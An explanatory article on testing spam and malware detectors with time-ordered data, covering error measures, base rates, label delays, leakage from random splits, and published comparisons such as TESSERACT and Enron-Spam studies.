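# Testing spam detectors on later data: what time-ordered evaluation shows about robustness to adapting spammers

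## Spam detectors and how they are tested

Spam is unwanted bulk messaging that carries advertising, fraud or malicious software. Legitimate messages are called ham. A spam detector is a program that labels each message, or on some services each account, as spam or ham to keep spam out of the inbox. Some detectors follow hand-written rules, and others learn from examples. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a review of the field, found that nearly every detector then in use relied on one or both of these methods.

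A learned detector's accuracy depends on how closely its training examples match the mail it later classifies, and mail changes over time. Researchers can test a detector on messages drawn at random from the same period as its training examples, or on messages that arrived later. Scores on later messages are usually lower, and people often treat them as evidence of how well the detector will hold up against spammers who change their methods.

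### From a message to a decision

A learned detector learns from messages that people have already labelled. It reduces each message to features, which are numbers or yes/no values that might be evidence of whether the message is spam. The simplest common scheme has one feature per word and ignores word order, but designers can add almost anything else. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) used about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other properties, including the sender's domain type and the hour of arrival (most junk mail came at night).

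For example, a detector trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages might receive the invented message "Claim your money today". The counts for "money" below come from a worked example by Cormack, and the rest are made up.

| Word | Spam containing it | Ham containing it | Odds of spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claim | 60 | 12 | 5 to 1 |
| your | 500 | 400 | 1.25 to 1 |
| money | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
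| today | 150 | 150 | 1 to 1 |

A naive Bayes detector, the type that Sahami and colleagues built, multiplies the odds, so 5 × 1.25 × 20 × 1 gives 125 to 1, or a probability of 0.992. It is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within spam and within ham, which is never quite true of real language. This calculation leaves out words that the message lacks, but they usually matter little. For example, the absence of "money" gives odds of 900 to 995, close to even.

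The 0.992 is the message's score. The detector compares it with a threshold that the person running the detector chooses. A threshold of 0.9 would mark this message as spam, but Sahami and colleagues used 0.999, which corresponds to odds of at least 999 to 1 that a message is spam, and at that threshold it goes to the inbox. Other learning methods compute the score differently, but most detectors also compare it with a threshold.

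### Counting the errors

Sahami and colleagues also ran a small test that provides all the basic measures. They trained a detector on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year of mail, then ran it on all 222 messages the user received the following week.

| | Detector's label: spam | Detector's label: ham | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actually spam | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Actually ham | 3 | 174 | 177 |
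| Total | 39 | 183 | 222 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of spam that the detector catches (36 of 45, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of ham that it wrongly labels as spam (3 of 177, or 1.7%). Precision is the share of its spam labels that are correct (36 of 39, or 92%). The base rate is the share of all messages that are spam (45 of 222 that week, or 20%).

Precision changes with the base rate, the share of mail that is spam, even when the detector behaves exactly as before. For a detector with 80% recall and a 1.7% false positive rate, precision is 99.9% when spam makes up 95% of mail, the level that Cormack gives for one person's mailbox in 2007. It is 71% when spam makes up 5%. *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) plotted one user's mail over a single month and found daily base rates between 32% and 90%. A difference in precision between two periods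 can therefore come entirely from a change in the share of spam. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, also depends on the base rate. A program that calls every message spam would be 95% accurate on that 2007 mailbox.

Recall and the false positive rate do not have this problem, but they depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold flags less ham but lets more spam through. To describe a detector independently of any one threshold, researchers plot the two rates against each other at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen ham message. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5. Cormack put typical values for e-mail at 0.999 or above, so high that he preferred to report the area above the curve instead.

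Blocking a ham message is usually a much worse error than missing a spam message. Missed spam usually irritates its reader for a moment, though phishing and viruses are exceptions. A blocked ham message may sit in a folder that nobody opens. Cormack lost an embassy's reply about a visa application this way, after somebody wrote a rule to stop a flood of bounced mail. After losing even one important message, a user has to start reading the spam folder again, so the detector saves much less work.

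Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, put numbers on this. They counted one blocked ham message as equal to λ missed spam messages and compared the cost of using a detector with the cost of having none:

total cost ratio = all spam ÷ (λ × blocked ham + missed spam)

The detector is worth having if the ratio is above 1. They set λ to 1 or 9 for systems that return a blocked message and ask the sender to try another address, and to 999 for systems that delete it. The week of mail in the table gives 45 ÷ (3λ + 9), which is 3.75 at λ = 1 and 1.25 at λ = 9. At λ = 999 it is about 0.015, and the user would be far better off without a detector. Sahami and colleagues nevertheless judged the detector fit for use after looking at the three blocked messages. One was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this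 spam...", and the other two were news stories of little importance to the user. The harm from false positives depends on which messages are lost, which the false positive rate does not measure.

### Training sets, test sets and the random split

A detector could score perfectly on the messages it learned from by memorising them, so testers hold some labelled messages back as a test set. The detector learns from the rest, called the training set, and testers measure its errors on the test set. In a random split, testers assign messages to the two sets at random.

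Cross-validation repeats the random split so that every message gets a turn in the test set. Androutsopoulos and colleagues assembled 2,893 messages, of which 2,412 came from a mailing list for linguists and 481 were spam. They divided the collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, repeated this for each part, and averaged the results. They chose this method because averages over ten tests are less prone to random variation than the result of a single split. The concern was reasonable, since one more blocked legitimate message in the one-week test above would have raised the false positive rate by more than half a percentage point. The same group used tenfold cross-validation again on personal e-mail in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000).

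Cross-validation assumes that test messages come from the same distribution as training messages, as if both sets had been drawn at random from all mail, past and future. But the messages a detector has to label in use do not exist yet when it is trained, and Cormack points out that nobody can sample them. Cross-validation thus estimates how the detector would do on more mail from the period it has already seen. Cormack warns against discarding such results, since every experiment rests on some limiting assumption, and recommends further experiments to measure how much the assumption matters.

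One way to do so is a time-ordered split, which divides the collection at a date so that every training message is older than every test message. Sahami and colleagues used one in 1998, in another experiment with 1,538 training messages and 251 that arrived later. Their best detector caught 98.3% of the spam in the later messages and blocked no ham, compared with 80% of the spam caught and three ham messages blocked in the one-week test. Both tests used later mail, so time order alone doesn't explain the gap. The 251 messages came from folders where users had already deleted much of their ham, while the one-week test used all incoming mail. The training data also differed. A time-ordered test can therefore still be too easy.

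### Spammers who change their messages

Spammers change their messages when they see some of them blocked. According to Cormack, they also routinely installed common detectors such as SpamAssassin, a free and widely used program, and tried their messages against them before sending. This makes it harder to justify assuming that training and test messages are drawn from the same pool, which might be a tolerable simplification if spam changed only for reasons unrelated to detectors.

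The sender of "Claim your money today" can get the message past the detector and still keep the offer clear to a human reader. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the sender writes "mo|ney", a disguise that Fawcett found in real spam. A detector that breaks words at punctuation splits this into "mo" and "ney", which count neither way because they were not in its training examples. The odds fall from 125:1 to 6.25:1, the score falls to 0.86, and the message gets through. If the sender also adds the word "meeting", which appeared in 10 of the spam examples and 100 of the ham, the odds are divided by ten and the score falls to 0.38, so the message would get through even with a threshold of 0.5.

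Evasion means altering spam so that a detector passes it while it still serves the spammer's purpose. A blank message would get past most detectors, but it would not count as evasion because it would sell nothing. Developers can respond to evasion by changing the detector. Some detectors, for example, came to strip out stray punctuation and to count its presence as a further sign of spam.

Concept drift is a wider term that covers any change over time in the messages, or in the relation between their features and the spam label, whatever the cause. For example, Christmas offers arrive in December regardless of filtering, and a user who changes jobs starts receiving ham with many unfamiliar words. Adversarial drift is the part of concept drift that spammers cause by changing their behaviour in response to detection. Real mailboxes contain both adversarial drift and other kinds, and message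 dates alone can't distinguish them. A word that suddenly appears in March's spam may come from a new product or from a new way of disguising spam.

If a detector trained on last year's mail works on this year's, that is presumably some evidence that it can withstand spammers who try to get past it, since this year's spam includes whatever tricks spammers took up in the meantime. But the result is hard to interpret, because the people who sent that spam may have been working against some other detector, or may have had no trouble getting delivered and so no reason to change anything.

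The 1998 study split its mail by date, but the text-classification studies that followed in 2000 used cross-validation instead, for its steadier averages. In 2003 Fawcett objected that researchers who treated spam as a static text problem had dealt with only part of it, because real mail arrives as a stream that changes for several reasons, including spammers' countermoves. Two years later the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations in the United States, opened a Spam Track. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes how each detector labelled messages one at a time in chronological order. The formal rules about which data a test may use, and from what date, came in the 2010s from researchers who study malware (malicious software), where detectors face opponents who behave much as spammers do.

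## What makes an evaluation temporally consistent

An evaluation is temporally consistent if the detector uses only messages, labels, features and settings that existed before the first test message arrived. Splitting a collection at a date is the first step, but later information can still reach the detector through its labels, vocabulary or threshold.

The design of a test can change a score by more than the choice of detector. In intrusion detection, the search for attacks on computer networks, careful studies disagree about which learning method works best. In one study, random forests (large sets of decision trees) reached 99.9% accuracy and two kinds of neural network reached 98%, while in two others neural networks did best. Le (2026) argues in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* that the most likely explanation is a difference in how the studies ran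 their tests.

### Three constraints on the messages

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three constraints for testing detectors of Android malware. They carry over to e-mail if spam takes the place of malicious apps and ham the place of harmless ones:

- **Order.** Every training message is older than every test message: time(a) < time(b) for each training message a and each test message b.
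- **Same period.** Within each test period, such as a month, the spam and the ham both come from that period.
- **Base rate.** The share of spam in the test data is close to the share that the detector would meet in use.

A time-ordered split satisfies the order constraint. The constraint is a strict inequality, so if a collection records only the day of arrival, all messages from one day must go on the same side of the cut.

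The same-period constraint is easier to break without noticing. If the spam in a test set arrived in 2026 and the ham in 2023, a detector can score well by recognizing which year a message came from. Android apps have the same problem, because an app can only call system functions that existed when its developer wrote it.

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect with F1, which combines precision and recall into one score: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The one-week test by Sahami and colleagues, with 92% precision and 80% recall, gives an F1 of 0.86. For DREBIN, a simple linear malware detector, F1 was 0.58 when both classes came from matching periods and 0.77 when they did not. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study from three years of apps to five, under the same title, *TESSERACT*. In their results, mismatched periods lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.47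 to 0.30. A mismatch therefore makes a score unreliable, and the true value may be higher or lower.

The base-rate constraint has little to do with time. A test that handles every message's date correctly can still mislead if it contains too much or too little spam. In one experiment, Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from 2014, 90% of which were malicious, and tested it on apps from the next two years. F1 was 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.94 when 90% were. Both tests used the same malicious apps, but the second had fewer harmless ones, which raised precision and left recall unchanged.

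For a realistic rate on Android, they gathered estimates ranging from 6% to 18.8% and settled on 10%, with each month between 8% and 12%. E-mail has no comparable figure because the share of spam varies so much between mailboxes and from day to day. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) used the mail of two people. Spam made up 95% of one person's messages and, in the last month, 76% of the other's. The second person's spam also dropped abruptly in November 2008 when McColo, a hosting company that many spammers relied on, went offline, a change unrelated to how well any detector worked.

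A tester who has a complete mailbox can keep every message, so the base rate of spam changes over time as it did in reality. If spam and ham come from separate collections, the tester has to choose the rate. The right choice also depends on where the detector sits. If a mail server first rejects mail from known spam sources, a detector behind it receives a much lower share of spam than the server does.

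### Collections that join spam and ham from different years

Few people will publish their own ham, so researchers often take ham from one source and spam from another. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, by Metsis and colleagues, built the well-known Enron-Spam collection by combining ham from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, with what it called "fresh" spam. The ham came from six employees and the spam from four other sources, according to *User-centered Spam Detection using Linear and Non-Linear Machine Learning Models* (Singh, 2019), which repeated and extended the experiments. Metsis and colleagues kept each class in its original order and inserted the spam at random points among the ham.

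The ham in Enron-Spam can hardly be much later than 2001, and the spam is probably some years newer. A test that trains on the first part of the collection and tests on the rest keeps each class in order but violates the same-period constraint throughout. Any word that came into use between the two periods is a clue to the class, and so is any difference in formatting. For example, the release of the Enron mail described in EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset* has standardised dates, newly created message IDs and some missing headers (the lines at the top of an e-mail that record its sender, route and date). A detector that reads headers could separate such ham from ordinary spam by its format alone. These clues matter less for the original purpose of Enron-Spam, which was to compare five versions of naive Bayes that all had the same clues, but they matter a lot for measuring how a detector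 copes with later mail.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested what happens when ham and spam come from different dates in the training data but not in the test data. They kept the most recent month of mail as a fixed test set and trained a detector on progressively older messages. Replacing only the ham or only the spam with older messages raised the error more than replacing both, although they had expected the error to depend on the average age of the training messages. When they combined new spam with old ham, the error also jumped around the point where the old ham came from the previous calendar year.

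The detector had partly learned to separate old messages from recent ones. Training on recent spam and old ham teaches a detector that a recent date is a sign of spam, but all the ham in the test month is recent too. This suggests why a mismatch can move a score in either direction. If the training and test data share the same mismatch, the date clues help the detector and the score is too high. If only the training data are mismatched, the clues work against the detector, and the score accurately measures a badly trained detector.

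To find clues to a message's age, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained their spam detector to tell new messages from old ones and looked at what it relied on. Besides the date in the header, it used the dates in quoted replies, the daylight-saving offset, the names and software versions of mail servers, automatically generated IDs and phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year". Once they had removed such clues, mixing spam and ham of different ages could help. The same check works on any collection. If a detector can easily tell one year's ham from another's, then in a corpus that takes its spam and ham from different years, it can probably identify some of the spam by age alone.

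A corpus can also come with a single ordering for both classes. The 2005 TREC public spam corpus, for example, has one chronological index covering all 92,189 messages. This makes the order constraint easy to apply, but the spam and ham may still have been collected in different periods, because whoever compiles a corpus can assign new dates to messages. Testers therefore need to know where each class came from as well as the order of the messages.

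### Labels as people knew them at the time

The training labels also have to have been available when the detector was built. A message that arrived in March may get its correct label only in May, when enough recipients have complained about it. A detector built in April could not have used that label, even though the message had already arrived.

Malware research provides the clearest measurement of this effect. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) used 1.1 million files submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus products. These products often miss new malware at first. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. To label the files, the researchers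 requested new scans in early 2015 for every file with fewer than ten detections, and counted a file as malicious if at least four products flagged it.

They then tested the same detector in three ways. Each test scored the detector's answers against the settled labels, which is correct because the score should reflect what each file really was. The tests differed in what the detector could learn from.

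| Test | Order of files | Training labels | Malware caught at a 0.5% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-validation | Ignored | Settled later | 92% |
| Files in order | Respected | Settled later | 91% |
| Files and labels in order | Respected | As known at the time | 72% |

Ordering the files by time lowered the score by one percentage point, and restricting the labels to those available at the time of training lowered it by another 19. The order probably made so little difference because the researchers retrained the detector every week on all earlier files, so it had usually trained on a file closely related to each test file. The labels mattered because the hard part of detecting malware is recognising the first example of a new kind, and a training set with labels from the future already contains that example with the correct label.

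Miller and colleagues also tested cases in between, this time at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 76% of malware with the labels known at the time, 80% if it received the settled label four weeks after each file appeared, 84% if it received it after one week, and 92% if it had the settled labels from the start. Even a one-week delay lowered the detection rate by eight percentage points. The researchers treat the 80% and 84% as the most that more frequent scanning could achieve, since some malware stays undetected for much longer than a month.

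These numbers probably overstate the problem for ordinary e-mail spam. As Miller and colleagues point out, a person can label text by reading it, while labelling malware takes expert analysis. Most people recognise an advertisement for pills immediately. Phishing is harder to label, because a good imitation of a bank's message may fool its readers until somebody loses money. Labels for social media accounts can also come late if they depend on the service suspending the account. Some labels never arrive, because users who don't open the spam folder can't report the legitimate mail in it.

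Public corpora tend to hide these delays. The labels for TREC's 2005 corpus came from iterative adjudication, which is a good way to find out what each message really was. But a detector trained on such labels gets faster and more accurate feedback than it would in use, unless the tester delays some labels or adds errors.

### Features, thresholds and blocklists

Choosing a vocabulary can leak information from the test period even if the detector never trains on a test message. Listing every word in the whole collection does little harm to a naive Bayes detector, which ignores words that were not in its training data. Picking the 500 words that best separate spam from ham across the whole collection is much worse, because it keeps words that still work in the test period and drops words that spammers stop using by then.

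Kan and colleagues avoided this when they cut more than two million app features down to 10,000. They trained a detector on data from 2014 only, kept the features it weighted most heavily, and used that list for all their tests on data from 2015 to 2018. The equivalent for spam is to choose the words from the training messages and use the same list in every later test.

Settings should also be chosen using only data from before the test period. To choose the share of malware in their training data, Pendlebury and colleagues trained with each option on the first eight months of their training year, compared the results on the last four months, and retrained on the full year with the best option. They didn't look at the test years until they had finished. A spam threshold should be chosen the same way. The tester can set aside the last part of the training period, find the threshold that blocks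 an acceptable share of its ham, and keep that threshold for the whole test.

Blocklists can also make an evaluation temporally inconsistent, though less obviously. Many detectors check each message's sender against a blocklist, which is a list of addresses or domains that have sent spam. If a tester runs a message from 2020 through a detector today, the detector checks today's list. The sender may be on that list because of the same campaign the test message belongs to (a set of near-identical spam messages that one operation sends over a limited period). Operators also remove old entries, so a sender that was listed in 2020 may no longer be there. A consistent test needs either a saved copy of the list from the time each message arrived or saved answers to the original look-ups. Without either, the tester should switch the look-ups off and report this, because the score is then for a weaker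 detector than the one people use.

### Forged dates

A temporally consistent evaluation requires the tester to know when each message arrived. The date in an e-mail's header is unreliable because the sender's software writes it, and a spammer can set it to anything. If a spam message arrives in June 2026 with a header date of 2019, splitting the collection by header date puts it in the training set. A detector that should be trained only on messages from 2025 or earlier is then also trained on spam from 2026.

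The recipient's mail server also records when it received the message, and the sender can't change that record. Martins da Cruz and Cormack split their mail by delivery date for their experiments. The false sending date can stay in the message as a feature, since a seven-year gap between sending and delivery is good evidence of spam and was available to the detector when the message arrived.

For malware collections, Pendlebury and colleagues recommend using the most reliable timestamp available and discarding objects with impossible dates, such as dates in the future. They also compared the dates of about 25,000 of their apps with the dates on which VirusTotal first saw them. Discarding is riskier with e-mail because most people who send ham have no reason to falsify the date, so throwing out messages with impossible dates would mostly remove one particular kind of spam. It's better to keep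 these messages and date them by delivery time.

### Pretrained language models

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, before anyone adapts it to a task such as spam detection. The text has a cutoff date, after which the developer added nothing.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with a pretraining cutoff of January 2026 on labelled mail from 2006, then tests it on mail from 2007. The labelled messages are in the right order, but nobody could have built this detector in 2006. The model's pretraining text may include news reports about the scams of 2007, or security blogs that quote the messages word for word. It may also include the test corpus, with its labels, if the corpus was on the web. The text also covers companies, products and events that were unknown when the training mail was sent, so no detector built then could have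 used that information.

The test is consistent only if the pretraining cutoff, like everything else, comes before the first test message. For the model in this example, the test mail would have to be from February 2026 or later. Old public corpora therefore can't show how well a recent language model copes with future spam, however carefully the tester splits them. They can still show which of two models labels those messages better, although one model may have seen more of the corpus.

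It is hard to measure how much a model's score depends on having seen text about the test messages during training. A tester could compare the model's scores on mail from just before and just after its training cutoff. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had relied on such text for the earlier messages, but the spam may also have changed. Testing a model with an earlier cutoff helps to separate the two explanations. If its score drops in the same month, the spam probably became harder to detect.

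### Training and test windows

The order constraint does not determine how much mail the detector trains on, how often it is retrained or how soon the test begins. The table shows the common designs for a year of mail.

| Design | Training messages | Test messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single cut | January to June | July to December, with a score for each month |
| Expanding window | January to June, then January to July, and so on | The month after each training window |
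| Rolling window | January to June, then February to July, and so on | The month after each training window |
| Gap | January to June | September onwards, or any later month |

With a single cut, the tester builds the detector, including its vocabulary and threshold, from the earlier messages and then freezes it. The tester scores each later month separately to see how performance changes. Pendlebury and colleagues trained on one year of apps and tested on the following two years. They recommend a test period longer than the training period for measuring long-term performance.

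Each test period must also be long enough to give stable scores. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 apps in each period. Tests of spam detectors may need more than 1,000 messages per period, because the false positive rates that matter are so low. If 800 of 1,000 messages are spam, only 200 are ham, and a single blocked ham message changes the false positive rate by half a percentage point.

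An expanding window produces an updated detector, which the tester retrains as new labels come in. For example, the tester trains on the first six months, tests on the seventh, adds the seventh month to the training data and tests on the eighth. Miller and colleagues did this with weekly periods, and Metsis and colleagues used batches of 100 messages. Message-by-message testing uses the smallest possible batch, a single message. A rolling window works the same way, except that the oldest month drops out as each new one is added, so the detector is no longer trained on old spam. These names aren't standard. Miller and colleagues call their test a rolling window, although they kept all earlier files.

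Scores from updated and frozen detectors measure different things. If a detector is retrained on new labels every month, its score may hold steady because spam changed very little or because retraining kept up with large changes.

A gap between the training and test periods excludes the mail sent during that time. This can make the evaluation more realistic. If correct labels take four weeks to arrive, the newest usable training message is four weeks old when testing starts. A gap also makes it less likely that a single campaign appears in both the training and test data.

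Martins da Cruz and Cormack used gaps between training and test mail to measure the effect of age on its own. They kept the test month fixed and moved a one-month training window back in steps of one month for one mailbox and 15 days for the other. With a single cut, a low score in December may mean that the detector has become outdated or just that December's spam was unusually hard. Fixing the test month solves this problem because the test messages are equally hard every time. However, the results describe only one month of mail, which might not be typical.

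### Averaging over time

A test with monthly scores produces a curve, and two curves can be awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a single number, the area under time (AUT). For a measure f, such as F1, with scores f(1) to f(N) in N successive test periods:

AUT(f, N) = 1 ÷ (N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2

The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For example, a detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has pair averages of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, which average to an AUT of 0.70.

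Pendlebury and colleagues present AUT as a measure of robustness to decline over time, but it measures average F1 over the test period. A detector whose F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over three months can have an AUT of 0.70, the same as one that scores 0.7 every month or one that climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. The falling detector has lost almost half its F1 and may be useless by the next month, while the other two have lost nothing. That difference matters to anyone choosing a detector to run without updates.

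Real results show the same thing. Over 48 months, Kan and colleagues got an AUT of 0.50 for DREBIN and 0.49 for a neural network with the same input features. The yearly figures were less alike:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The neural network was better only in the second year. Kan and colleagues had judged it more robust in their earlier study, which stopped after 24 months, when the network led 0.64 to 0.58. They withdrew that conclusion after the longer test and now recommend calculating AUT for shorter stretches as well as for the whole period. An AUT also means little without the number of months it covers.

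AUT has the weaknesses of the measure it summarizes. F1 includes precision, so it changes with the base rate. With recall and false positive rate fixed at their values from the one-week test, F1 is 0.89 when spam makes up 95% of mail and 0.75 when it makes up 5%, so the F1 curve would fall if spam became rarer during the test.

It therefore helps to report monthly recall and false positive rate alongside AUT, using a threshold fixed on earlier data. These two rates don't depend on the base rate of spam, and they describe what users would have experienced, because the person running a detector has to pick a threshold before the mail arrives.

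Measures that cover every threshold can hide a serious failure. In the earlier example, a spammer cut a message's score from 0.992 to 0.38 by writing "mo|ney" and adding the word "meeting". If all spammers did the same and nearly all ham scored below 0.3, the area under the ROC curve would stay close to 1, because spam would still score higher than nearly all ham. But at a threshold of 0.9, the detector would catch none of the spam.

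A tester who picks the threshold after the test can miss the failure in the same way, since lowering it to 0.35 would make the detector look fine. Even careful studies do this to some extent. Miller and colleagues took their 72% from a curve they drew from the test results, so they knew which threshold gave exactly 0.5% false positives only once the test was over. An operator who had set the threshold in advance, aiming for 0.5%, would have got a different false positive rate, perhaps catching more malware and blocking more harmless files, or doing less of both.

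## Why random splits overstate performance

Fu and Silver (2004), in *Time-Sensitive Sampling for Spam Filtering*, found that cross-validation overestimates how accurately an e-mail filter will classify future messages. Cross-validation mixes old and new messages, so the training set is more likely to contain messages similar to those in the test set.

A random split can put similar messages in both the training and test sets. They may be similar because one operation sent them, or because they use words and web addresses that came into use at about the same time. A random split also trains the detector on mail from both before and after each test message, which helps it follow gradual changes. All three causes raise the score, but they have different implications for how well the detector will handle new spam.

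### Copies on both sides of the split

Cormack estimates that a spammer can make a profit if perhaps one recipient in ten thousand responds, or even fewer, so a campaign has to be very large. Its messages may differ slightly, for example by greeting each recipient by name, but a detector trained on a few of them will usually recognise the rest.

A random split nearly always puts messages from a large campaign in both the training set and the test set. Suppose each message has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If a collection contains n messages from a campaign, the chance that a test message has no others from its campaign in the training set is 0.2 to the power n − 1. That is 20% for a campaign with two messages and 0.16% for one with five. For large campaigns, the test therefore measures whether the detector can recognise spam when somebody has already labelled other copies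 of it, but a new campaign has no labelled copies on its first day.

The size of this effect depends on how the researchers collected the mail. A campaign of a million messages may put only two or three in one person's mailbox, but hundreds in a collection that pools many mailboxes. Ham leaks too, since newsletters and automatic notifications also come in near-identical series. A random split can therefore understate the false positive rate as well as overstate recall.

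### Words from the future

Even if a random split kept each campaign entirely in the training set or the test set, the detector could still train on later information. Suppose two unrelated operations start advertising the same new diet pill in October. A random split may put one operation's messages in the training set and the other's in the test set. The detector then learns the pill's name from the first operation's messages and uses it to catch the second's, although a detector built in September could not have learned that name.

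One word can change whether a message is blocked. In the earlier example, "claim", "your" and "today" gave odds of 6.25 to 1 and a score of 0.86. If the message also contains the pill's name, a detector that has learned odds of 20 to 1 for that name raises the score to 0.992. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector from the random split blocks the message and the one from September lets it through.

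Ham vocabulary changes too, sometimes suddenly. In the Enron mail that Martins da Cruz and Cormack examined, the number of ham messages rose from 2,630 in September 2001 to 10,413 in October, as the company was collapsing. A detector trained on mail up to September would have seen little of the language of that crisis, while a random split would put thousands of examples in the training data. Martins da Cruz and Cormack considered the collection too unusual for studying the effects of time.

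### Test messages in the middle of the training period

Some changes are gradual and involve no new words. Suppose the word "account" is equally common in spam and ham in January, but phishing slowly makes it more common in spam, until the odds reach 4 to 1 in December. A detector trained on messages from the whole year learns odds of roughly 2.5 to 1, while one trained on January to June learns roughly 1.7 to 1, which is much further from December's odds.

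In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found a real change of this kind in news headlines, where the spelling "US" became more common than "U.S." over time. They trained one headline-writing program on articles from 1994 to 1998 and another on articles from 1999 to 2003. The second used the newer spelling more often and wrote better headlines for articles from 2004.

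With a random split, a detector tested on a message from 10 June has usually trained on messages from 9 and 11 June. If the training data instead stops at the end of June, a test message from December is at least five months newer than anything the detector trained on. Classifying messages from the same period as the training data is much easier than classifying later ones.

### A worked example

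Suppose a detector catches 99% of spam from campaigns it has trained on and 60% of spam from new campaigns. All the campaigns in the collection are large. The tester tries a random split, a time-ordered split, and a split that ignores dates and randomly assigns each whole campaign to either the training set or the test set.

| Split | Test spam from new campaigns | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Almost none | About 99% |
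| Time-ordered | 70% | 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 72% |
| Campaigns kept whole | All | 60% |

Recall is 27 percentage points lower on the time-ordered split than on the random one. In this example, the whole drop comes from having fewer familiar campaigns in the test. The detector catches 60% of messages from new campaigns in both the earlier and later periods, so new campaigns did not become harder to catch. A tester who ran only these two splits might wrongly conclude that spammers had found better methods.

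The conclusion would be different if the time-ordered test gave a recall of 65%. Familiar campaigns would still contribute 0.3 × 0.99, or about 30 points, so the other 35 would have to come from new campaigns, which make up 70% of the spam. The detector would therefore be catching 50% of the new campaigns' messages, compared with 60% when the new campaigns came from the same period as the training data. That ten-point difference is an effect of time, and it includes both the loss of future vocabulary from the training data and any real change in how spammers write. These tests can't separate the two.

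This calculation assumes that the detector still catches 99% of the old campaigns' spam, which may be wrong if their senders have rewritten it. Scoring old and new campaigns separately in the later period is safer than working backwards from a total. The tester should also use training sets of the same size in every test.

The example also shows how recall can fall month after month even when spam gets no harder to detect. If new campaigns make up 30% of spam in the first month after the cut, 70% in the second and 95% in the third, recall falls from 87% to 72% to 62%, then levels off at 60% once the old campaigns have ended. The decline here reflects only how long campaigns last, although a curve of this shape could be mistaken for evidence that the detector is getting worse at catching spam as it changes.

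### Comparisons on spam

Few good comparisons exist for e-mail. One is *Batch and Online Spam Filter Comparison* (Cormack and Bratko, 2006). According to Martins da Cruz and Cormack's summary, it found that presenting messages in chronological order evaluates a spam filter more accurately than a batch test that ignores order. If the chronological test also corrects the detector after each message, as the TREC tests did, order is not the only difference between the two tests. The detector can then learn about a new campaign from its first message, so its score needn't be lower than in a batch test.

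Abi-Haidar and Rocha (2008), in *Adaptive Spam Detection Inspired by a Cross-Regulation Model of Immune Dynamics*, came close to making a comparison. Their detector keeps two counts for each word, modelled on two kinds of immune cell, and adjusts them as it labels new messages. They tested it and a naive Bayes detector on six mailboxes from the Enron-Spam collection.

They described their first test as cross-validation, but in each run the 200 test messages came after the 200 training messages, so it was really a series of short time-ordered splits. The immune detector's average F1 was 0.90, and 0.89 when they shuffled the order of the test messages. They concluded that arrival times seemed largely irrelevant. But the shuffle only tested whether message order affects a detector that adjusts itself while working. It didn't move any test messages into the training set, so the detector gained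 no information from the future.

In their second test, Abi-Haidar and Rocha trained each detector once, on the first 200 messages, and scored it on a window of 200 later messages that moved forward ten messages at a time for about 260 steps. Naive Bayes had an average F1 between 0.92 and 0.96 on each mailbox, no worse than its average of 0.92 in the first test. They also fitted straight lines to the error rates over time, found slopes close to zero, and concluded that these mailboxes contained little concept drift.

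The slopes seem to give the change per step of the window, since that fits the reported spread of the scores. On the third mailbox, the share of spam that naive Bayes missed rose by 0.05 percentage points per step, or about 13 points over the 260 steps. On three others it rose by 0.03 or 0.04 points per step, or roughly 8 to 10 points in total. It stayed flat on the remaining two. Naive Bayes therefore probably got substantially worse on four of the six mailboxes, although the averages don't show it.

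Even this is weak evidence about spam in general, because the mismatched dates in Enron-Spam may have kept the scores high throughout, and each detector was trained on only 200 messages.

### A comparison on Android malware

The clearest large comparison comes from malware detection. Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test DREBIN and a second published detector, MaMaDroid, which analyzes the calls between functions in an app's code. The table gives both detectors' F1 scores.

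| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

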